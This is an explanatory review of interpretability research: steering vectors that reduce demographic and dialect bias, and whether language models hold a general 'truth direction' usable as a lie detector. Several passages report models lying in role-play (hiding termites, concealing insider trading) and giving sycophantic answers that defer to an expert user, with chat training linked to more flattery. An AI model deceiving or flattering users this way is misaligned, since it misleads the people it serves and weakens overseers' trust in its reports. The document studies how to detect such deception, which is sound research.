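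On StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and other sentences, the vectors raised the score by an average of only 1 point. The gender and race vectors raised it by 4.3 and 3.0 points, but the religion vector lowered it by 4.1. Fine-tuning on the same BBQ data did better on all three. So the vectors carried over well to another question-answering test but poorly to a test of sentence probabilities. They may have changed how Mistral answers questions about people more than they changed the associations behind those answers.

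Siddique and colleagues found that steering damaged general ability less than the other methods they compared. Steering lowered the MMLU score from 50.7% to 46.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

A better bias score can also come from suppressing the wrong outputs. Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so a push along one direction disturbs more behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a related explanation for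 such side effects, that different behaviours share the same subspaces.

This result is worrying for practical use because nearly every model people talk to is fine-tuned. The models in the two hiring studies were also fine-tuned.

### Steering towards a dialect

Some biases can't be fixed by erasing information from a model. African American English has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. Given the text "But I ain't doing no dishes", five out of six models preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) set out to change this preference in models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Erasing information about the dialect would not help, because a model needs to recognise the dialect to match it.

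The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English. They used 7,000 of the resulting pairs to compute the difference in mean activations between the two dialects at each layer. To choose which layers to steer, they added noise to the words that mark the dialect, then restored the original activation at one layer at a time. They steered at the four layers where this recovered the most of the model's preference for a matching continuation, and steered more strongly where the effect was larger.

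On 2,000 new pairs, steering increased how often the models chose the matching continuation for dialect texts by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning with LoRA. Prompting also did worse than steering. The steered models still chose the matching continuation only 50% to 66% of the time. Three native speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 10%.

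The edit had mostly small effects on standard English. The models matched standard English texts with standard continuations almost as often as before, within 3 points. Perplexity rose by less than 5% in five models, but by 19% in Phi-3.

The vector also helped with classifying the sentiment of tweets. Models often label a tweet's sentiment differently depending on the dialect, and steering made the labels for the two versions agree more often in all six models. In Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose from 51% to 65%. This is some evidence that the direction is not specific to choosing continuations. But all the test texts came from the same collection of tweets, so nobody knows yet whether the vector works on speech, emails or job applications.

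### Is this the word-embedding failure again?

None of the studies that edited race, gender or dialect ran Gonen and Goldberg's test for remaining information, which here would mean training a new probe on the edited activations. Nguyen and Tan measured yes-or-no decisions, as did Karvonen and Marks, who say they did not aim to erase race or gender from the model. Anthropic and Siddique's group measured answers to test questions and the probabilities of sentences. The dialect study measured continuations and sentiment labels. These studies therefore provide evidence about how the edits affect the model's outputs, but almost none about whether they remove all the information about race, gender or dialect.

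Simple arithmetic suggests that race stays readable after Karvonen and Marks's edit. Under the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe fails only if both groups have the same average activation. In the earlier example, the difference of means was (3, 4). Suppose activations scatter twice as widely in the first number as in the second. Karvonen and Marks divide each entry by its scatter, which turns (3, 4) into (1.5, 4). Moving every activation to the midpoint along this new direction leaves the two averages apart by about (1.3, −0.5), and a linear probe can use that difference. The same should hold in a real model at the first layer they edit. At later layers, the earlier edits have already changed the activations, so one would have to measure whether race stays readable.

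So this edit probably does repeat the failure in the narrow sense that traces of the bias remain, yet the decisions came out nearly equal. One reason may be that the later layers of a transformer, unlike the new classifier that worried Gonen and Goldberg, were trained before the edit and may never have used those traces. Fine-tuning the edited model on biased hiring decisions would weaken this protection, because the later layers could then learn to use them.

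An unedited model can also make equal decisions about groups that it represents differently. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured both decisions and representations in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They computed a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", then applied it to a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task. Steering Gemma-2-2B along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering against it lowered the rate to 25%. Applicants' projections on directions like this one differed by race and gender, although their hiring rates did not differ significantly.

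The evidence is weaker for Llama-3-8B. It hired 95% of applicants, which leaves little room for a gap, and the applicants it rejected often had higher projections on the expertise direction than those it accepted. For the Gemma models, the result suggests that demographic differences can exist along a direction that affects hiring without being large enough to change many decisions. A stricter hiring standard might make these differences affect more decisions, because more applicants would then be close to the cutoff. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks found that when commercial models had to reason before answering, adding Meta's description produced little racial bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

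## Does one truth direction serve for every kind of statement?

A lie detector needs a truth direction that works on every kind of statement, and researchers disagree about whether any direction is that general. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) titled their paper *Truth is Universal*, while Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) titled theirs *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the statements the two groups used, the layer they read and how they compared directions.

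### The case for a general direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in three Llama 2 models using very simple statements. Each set of statements had one topic and one template. One set was about which countries cities are in, another about what Spanish words mean, and a third about which of two numbers is larger. Marks and Tegmark also made versions with "not" and versions that joined two statements with "and" or "or".

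*The Geometry of Truth* first tested where a model might store whether a statement is true. It gave a 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replaced the model's activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the answer moved the answer towards "TRUE". The activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, are the most likely to represent whether the whole statement is true. Most later studies of statements supplied to a model read the activations there.

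In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups when plotted along the first two principal components. The first component for the city statements also separated true from false in other sets, including number comparisons, translations and mixed collections of claims. The pattern was more general in larger models. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle-sized model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the largest model they separated in the same direction for both.

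Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a single linear classifier on more than 40 datasets and tested it on other tasks and subjects. Adding more kinds of data improved it considerably, while the number of examples mattered less. They took these results as support for a universal truth direction.

A model may develop a truth direction because it helps predict text. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks which kind of text it is processing can better predict the next words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property, and it developed a linear separation between true and false. However, a toy model can't show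 that large models acquire a truth direction the same way.

### The problem with "not"

The best-known evidence against a general truth direction comes from negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early truth classifier, trained only on plain statements, failed on the same statements with "not" added. Such probes often do worse than chance on negated statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) trained a direction on plain statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

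Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained only on statements without negation may pick up how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are associated in both the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France". Such a probe cannot separate association from truth.

Bürger and colleagues turned this into a geometric account. They approximated the activation $a$ at the end of a statement as

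$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* $t_G$ always points from false to true. The *polarity-sensitive direction* $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

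Suppose activations have only two numbers, with $\mu = (0, 0)$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A probe trained on plain statements finds the direction that separates them best, which is (1, 2) scaled to length 1:

| Statement | Activation | Projection on the plain-trained direction | Projection on $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −2.24 | −1 |
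| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −1.34 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 1.34 | −1 |

The direction trained on plain statements reverses on negated ones because $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. If the two had the same length, all negated statements would project to zero and the probe could not separate true from false. If $t_P$ were shorter, the probe would classify them correctly. In every case $t_G$ classifies all four statements correctly, and training a probe on plain and negated statements together can find it.

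In Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues learned $t_G$ from five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it classified both plain and negated statements accurately. A detector built on $t_G$ reached 94% accuracy on new topics, about the same as a logistic probe trained on the same mixture. On statements with "and" or "or", which neither was trained on, the detector reached 75% and the logistic probe 70%.

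They also tested the detector on lies that the model told in role-play. In one of 26 scenarios, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, the detector was right 95% of the time and the logistic probe 79%. That is impressive for a detector trained on statements about cities and chemical symbols, although about a hundred replies from one model are a small test.

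The general direction does not contain everything the model represents about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within a particular topic. A probe retrained on data that included "and" statements could also classify both "and" and "or" statements again, so some broader information about truth remained too. They considered this remaining information minor because it accounted for little of the variation, but it means the direction fails the completeness test.

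### How the picture changes with depth and model

Those results for Llama 3 8B come from layer 12, where the representations of true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes only one stage of the computation.

At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. In the formula above, each share grows with the square of the vector's length, so $t_P$ was nearly twice as long as $t_G$, as in the table. This explains why the probes trained on plain statements reversed on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12 the shares were equal, at about 33% each. By layer 16 $t_G$ had the larger share, $t_P$ was weakening, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements. For simple facts, a single direction is therefore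 nearly enough if it is read from a late enough layer.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B. The direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negated versions in early layers, perpendicular to it a little later, and aligned with it after that. Adding context seems to produce a similar pattern. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for statements with and without context in four models, and found that the two were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

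Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the difference to the model instead. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. In Llama-2-7B the probes failed on every topic. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its chat version. Since four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, Bao and colleagues blame the earlier failures on weak models rather than weak probes.

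This is reasonable evidence that capability matters, but it doesn't rule out depth as the explanation, because each model was read at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two vectors equally strong and where one would expect near-random results on negated statements. Reading it a few layers later might have raised its score. The standard for success was also low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

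Other tests by Bao and colleagues support a general direction more clearly. Probes trained on plain and negated statements worked on "and" and "or" statements for every topic in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well on "or" statements for three topics. The same probes could also classify answers to exam and trivia questions as true or false. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. When Bao and colleagues kept only the trivia answers that a probe classified as true, 80% remained and accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction comes from what the model learned and not from the probe.

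### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Negation changes only one word, and a model can still judge the statement by recalling a single fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote two series of increasingly difficult statements to test how far a truth direction extends beyond recall.

The first series began with single facts about cities, negated facts and pairs of facts, then moved to counting. An easy counting statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and harder ones listed five or six cities. The second series used equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The false equations were wrong by at most 10, so they were not obviously false.

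Probes could detect truth in early to middle layers for recalled facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple facts worked well on negated and paired facts, but not on counting statements about longer lists. Even a probe trained on counting over two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The drop began with three-city lists. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country, so it may not need to count.

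These results include two kinds of failure. In the five-city case, the model holds information about whether the statement is true, but the simpler probe misses it. For equations with three operations, even a probe trained on them did badly, so there was little information for any direction to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge these equations at all. A small model may be unable to work out the answer before the statement ends, in which case the probe fails because the model can't do the arithmetic, and the result gives no evidence about how the model represents truth.

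Adding an instruction also changes the truth direction. The researchers compared statements on their own with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular, and at some layers a probe trained on one version lost much of its accuracy on the other. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

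The cue to answer seems to cause much of this change. Without the word "Answer", the directions were close to those for bare statements. When "Answer:" followed the statement, even a meaningless sentence in place of the question shifted the directions, though less than a real question did. But only questions about correctness improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly to simple facts without an instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. So asking a model to judge a statement may bring its representations of different kinds of truth closer together. This result is for Llama models; in the two Gemma models, instructions mainly helped probes trained on counting.

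### Judging the model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues studied whether a model's own answers were correct, rather than whether it identifies a given statement as true. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe that used the activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

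Probes for trivia and general knowledge worked on each other's questions, but biology and mathematics each needed a separate probe. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). When the researchers forced each probe to use as few activation dimensions as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. No weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes performed as well as the seventh's own probe, and neither did a more elaborate nonlinear classifier. They conclude that models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

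That conclusion is too strong for their data. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 suggests that two probes have something in common. One probe trained on all seven datasets also fell only slightly short of the seven separate ones. And a model often gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, so these probes may partly detect how confident the model is. Confidence could easily look different in an arithmetic problem and a trivia question even if the model represented truth the same way in both.

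A later paper found smaller cosines. In five models, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the directions for correct answers to questions about school science, university-level biology and common misconceptions. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B all the cosines were between -0.10 and 0.10.

### Why a small cosine can mislead

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong way to compare probes. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers. Their data varied along fewer than 100 directions, and along the rest the activations hardly moved. A probe's weights in those other directions have almost no effect on its output, yet they count fully in the cosine. They therefore weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along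 it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take two probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, which suggests that they disagree. But if the first number has a variance of 100 in the data and the second a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92. The two probes rank nearly all statements the same way.

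The weighted cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be an exact fit). The ordinary cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.56, and its value was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including some where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99.

The close fit is less surprising than it looks because the weighted cosine is, by definition, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is almost always right, any probe whose scores closely follow it must do well too. The measure also requires activations from the new domain, so developers can't use it to anticipate problems with a kind of lie that nobody has collected yet. But it shows that two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can score statements similarly. This weakens the geometric argument of Azizian and colleagues, though not their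 evidence from failed transfer.

### Five kinds of truth and one kind of flattery

Ying and colleagues built their own data to cover a wide range of true and false claims:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from "If A implies B and B implies C"
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
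- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

A sixth set contained *sycophantic lies*, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie, and the model switched on 8.5% of questions. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.

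Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They also worked on some earlier tests of deception, such as one with a simulated trader who hides the use of inside information. They failed, however, when the model had to play a dishonest person, and on sycophantic lies their AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also did badly on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe.

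The sycophantic answers may not be lies. If a professor of physics tells a model that the answer is D, the model may reasonably change its estimate, and a truth probe would then be right not to react. Ying and colleagues partly address this by keeping only questions on which the model was initially confident or, in a second version, initially correct. Both versions gave the same results, but new evidence can change even a confident answer. The specialised probe's high score does not show that the answers are lies either, because that probe could be detecting whether the user's opinion differs from the model's first answer.

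### What transfer can and cannot prove

Ying and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to transfer, a general direction may still exist that training did not find. Researchers have often treated such failures as evidence that there is none. In the negation example, a probe trained on plain statements learns (1, 2) and labels the negated ones backwards, even though (1, 0) would have worked for both. Nothing in the plain statements favours (1, 0), so training on more of them would not produce it. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes that Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while those trained on over 40 transferred well, which fits this explanation.

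A single direction can also classify a mixture of statements correctly when the model has no common representation of truth. Suppose that true and false trivia answers differ only in the first number of the activation, and mathematics answers only in the second. The direction (0.71, 0.71) then classifies both kinds correctly. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when they added their seven separate probes together and the result worked about as well as one probe trained on everything. Ying and colleagues mention the same possibility for their own general direction.

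Testing a probe on a kind of statement left out of its training data can distinguish the two cases. The probe should fail if it merely combines separate directions and succeed if it has found a shared one. The general direction of Bürger and colleagues worked on new topics and did moderately well on statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes of Azizian and colleagues mostly failed. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every kind of data they tested it on, so its success shows only that one direction can fit all of them. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new kind of deception.

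Vicidomini tested a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions. The direction along which pairs of true and false statements differed most had an AUROC of 0.638, while an ordinary linear probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the gap to a truth direction that varies with the material, but a linear probe also uses a single direction, so one direction was enough to reach 0.841 on the mixture. That direction was different from the one along which the pairs differed most.

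Good transfer doesn't prove that there is only one truth direction. Ying and colleagues removed truth directions in two stages, using an iterative method that Ravfogel and colleagues had developed to remove gender information. In the first stage, they applied it to all the data together. The first five directions it found were perpendicular to one another, and each could classify every kind of data. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading.

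They then removed further directions that only some kinds of data shared. In the second stage, they trained each new probe on one kind of data. Most of these probes were accurate on the kind they were trained on and close to chance on the others. So the model's activations contain both broad and narrow directions, and an ordinary probe combines them.

The number of directions is unreliable, because the same method had overcounted gender directions in word embeddings. The narrow directions also might not represent truth, because a language model wrote most of the statements and could have worded the true and false ones in each set slightly differently. Still, the five broad directions are evidence against a single truth direction.

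A second experiment found directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth from the activations and trained new probes on the others. Those probes still worked perfectly on their own kind, but some no longer transferred to kinds they had handled before. If logical, empirical and fictional truth share a direction, for example, erasing logical truth also removes a direction that helps probes transfer between the other two. When the researchers fitted a simple model to the whole pattern of failures, it assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six kinds of data, and less to directions shared by all of them or used by only one. They call this range of directions the *truthfulness spectrum*.

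### How chat training changes the geometry

A probe trained on a base model may not work as well after the model has been trained into an assistant. Probes trained on ordinary true and false claims detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The directions of these probes and of probes trained on sycophantic lies were also less similar in the chat versions.

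Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. If further training separates agreeing with the user from saying something false, the model might agree more readily. But the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. The change in geometry could equally result from learning to flatter, or be a side effect of learning to hold a conversation. In the two Qwen models they tested, the shift appeared only when they penalised large probe weights much more heavily, so whether it appears depends partly on how the probe is trained. Even in the base models, no probe trained on ordinary claims reached 0.75 on sycophantic lies, so chat training widened an existing gap.

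## Do truth probes find truth, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe is trained to predict labels, so it can succeed by detecting any property that matches them. In most datasets, the true statements are also the ones the model represents as true, people commonly say, a user expects to hear, and the model is about to assert. A lie detector has to identify what the model represents as true, because a lie contradicts that representation.

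The statement "Humans have exactly five senses" can separate these properties. It is false, since people also sense balance and the position of their limbs, but it is widely repeated. The table gives four imaginary conversations about it.

| Conversation | True | Model represents it as true | Commonly said | User expects it | Model is about to assert it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never learned about balance answers a child | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
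| A better-informed model plays along with the child | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The better-informed model corrects the child | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The better-informed model answers a physiologist | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Any two of the five properties differ in at least one conversation, so if a probe tracked exactly one of them, its outputs would show which one.

Real datasets rarely allow such a test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noticed a sentence about the five senses among the "scientific facts" used to train an early truth probe. If that sentence is labeled "true", a probe scores better on it by detecting what people commonly believe than by detecting truth.

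They argue that more careful labelling can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, appearing in textbooks, or being accepted by scientists. Adding data can rule out some alternatives to truth, as negated statements ruled out word association. But separating truth from scientific acceptance would require a list of false claims that scientists now accept, and nobody has one.

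### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that the answer to a question can't be both "Yes" and "No", which holds whether or not the researcher knows the answer.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Then it trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising

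$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the *confidence loss*, requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001.

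The formula does not use the right answer. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so the method finds two groups of answers without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

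CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for favouring one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

A second experiment tested whether CCS merely detects what the model is about to say. Each prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model, at least, CCS had found something other than the answer the model was about to give.

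### What else satisfies the loss?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Such a probe gives probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't, so it wrongly answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" and "No" to "Is Paris in France?". Its loss is zero because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. They also proved that, once a small bias in the original loss is corrected, for any probe CCS might find, even an imperfect one, and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way with the same loss.

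The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar's group therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and followed each review with her opinion of it, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. CCS classified the reviews well when the prompt left Alice out, but when she was included, it predicted her opinion and classified the reviews badly. Two simpler methods that look for the largest differences among the activations behaved the same way. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the activations still contained the information needed to do so.

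Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead detect only whether the last word of the text repeats the word used for Alice's opinion. Another of their experiments leaves out her opinion on the text being classified. In the worked examples, Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer here, so probes do not always follow a character's view.

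*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the assumption behind these failures. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, their last word. CCS then works only if knowledge is the next most prominent difference, and the paper points out that it need not be.

Levinstein and Herrmann had also found that CCS fails on plain statements paired with their negations. Their probes for LLaMA 30B, which were small neural networks, reached low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned which sentence contained "not", despite the subtraction. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* adds that linear probes could not detect the "not" after the subtraction, but still found low-loss directions unrelated to truth.

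Stricter logical requirements would help only a little. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. More generally, the opinions of any consistent character obey the laws of logic, just as the truth does. Collin Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar's group doubts this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

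### What would make an internal state a belief?

Even a probe that is always right about the facts may not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast the market well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a probe can compute the truth from information that the model itself never uses to work out what is true.

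They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An internal state represents truth if it carries information about whether statements are true, if the model uses it for its task, and if it can be wrong. The third condition matters because a detector that always matched the facts would miss the model's mistaken belief in the first conversation in the table, where it sincerely gives the wrong number of senses.

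Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for belief, of which *use* best distinguishes beliefs from other things a probe might detect. They imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, the edited state was acting like a belief. Editing a state that held only the model's planned answer to a true-or-false question should not change its advice.

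This test is hard to apply widely. Researchers can predict how a model should behave after an edit changes a noun from singular to plural, but the effect of a changed belief depends on everything else the model is doing. For example, a deceptive model and an honest one both benefit from accurate beliefs but will behave quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein say that no comprehensive test of use exists yet. They treat all four standards as matters of degree, and think it is not very useful to say that a model has beliefs if none of its internal states meets the standards reasonably well.

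### Does a text predictor have any reason to track truth?

Some sceptics reject the premise that language models have beliefs to find. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, so it can contain knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit but still need accurate beliefs about companies to make it. A model trained only to predict text might likewise track truth because doing so improves its predictions. Shanahan also holds that a believer must be able to update its beliefs in response to evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that models change during training and also respond to new information in a prompt, although the second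 change disappears when the conversation ends. In a separate paper, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that language models represent the world, responding to the related objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts can fully explain what the models do.

The investor argument shows that truth-tracking is possible, and Levinstein and Herrmann claim little more than that. They accept that in some environments accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all, offer little advantage, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical.

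In a concrete case of the mechanism, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a small transformer whose truth direction helped it predict data in which true statements appeared together. Ying and colleagues note that the result does not show whether one such direction would cover several kinds of fact.

However, the pressure to predict text also favours representing things other than truth. To predict well what follows "Most people think that the number of human senses is", a model has to represent what people commonly say, and to predict a known liar's dialogue well, it has to represent what the liar would say. Popular misconceptions also appear near one another in real text, so a direction learned from such patterns could partly represent what a certain kind of writer would say. We should expect a capable model to represent both truth and the things that usually go with it, so the argument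 from prediction can't establish which of them a probe has found.

### Telling the model to lie

Instructions to lie can separate truth from what the user expects. For their *expectation-inverted* dataset, Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true or false statements as its replies. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. (This is a strained use of "lie", since an actor who accidentally says something true has only broken character.)

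The labels in this dataset are reversed, so a probe that detects literal truth would rank every true statement as honest and should have an AUROC near 0. A probe that detects whether a statement fits the user's expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. It seems that either the role-play disrupted whatever they were detecting, or they were detecting a mixture of the two.

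A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data was nearly perfect on data of that kind but had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Users ordinarily expect the truth, so a probe that had learned to detect what the user expects should have done well on both. A score well below 0.5 suggests that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

The joint probe that Ying's group counts as evidence for a general truth direction also did well on this dataset. But it has to score "Paris is in France" as honest after an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the dishonest prompt, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. It may be detecting whether the statement is appropriate to the situation, or combining separate directions.

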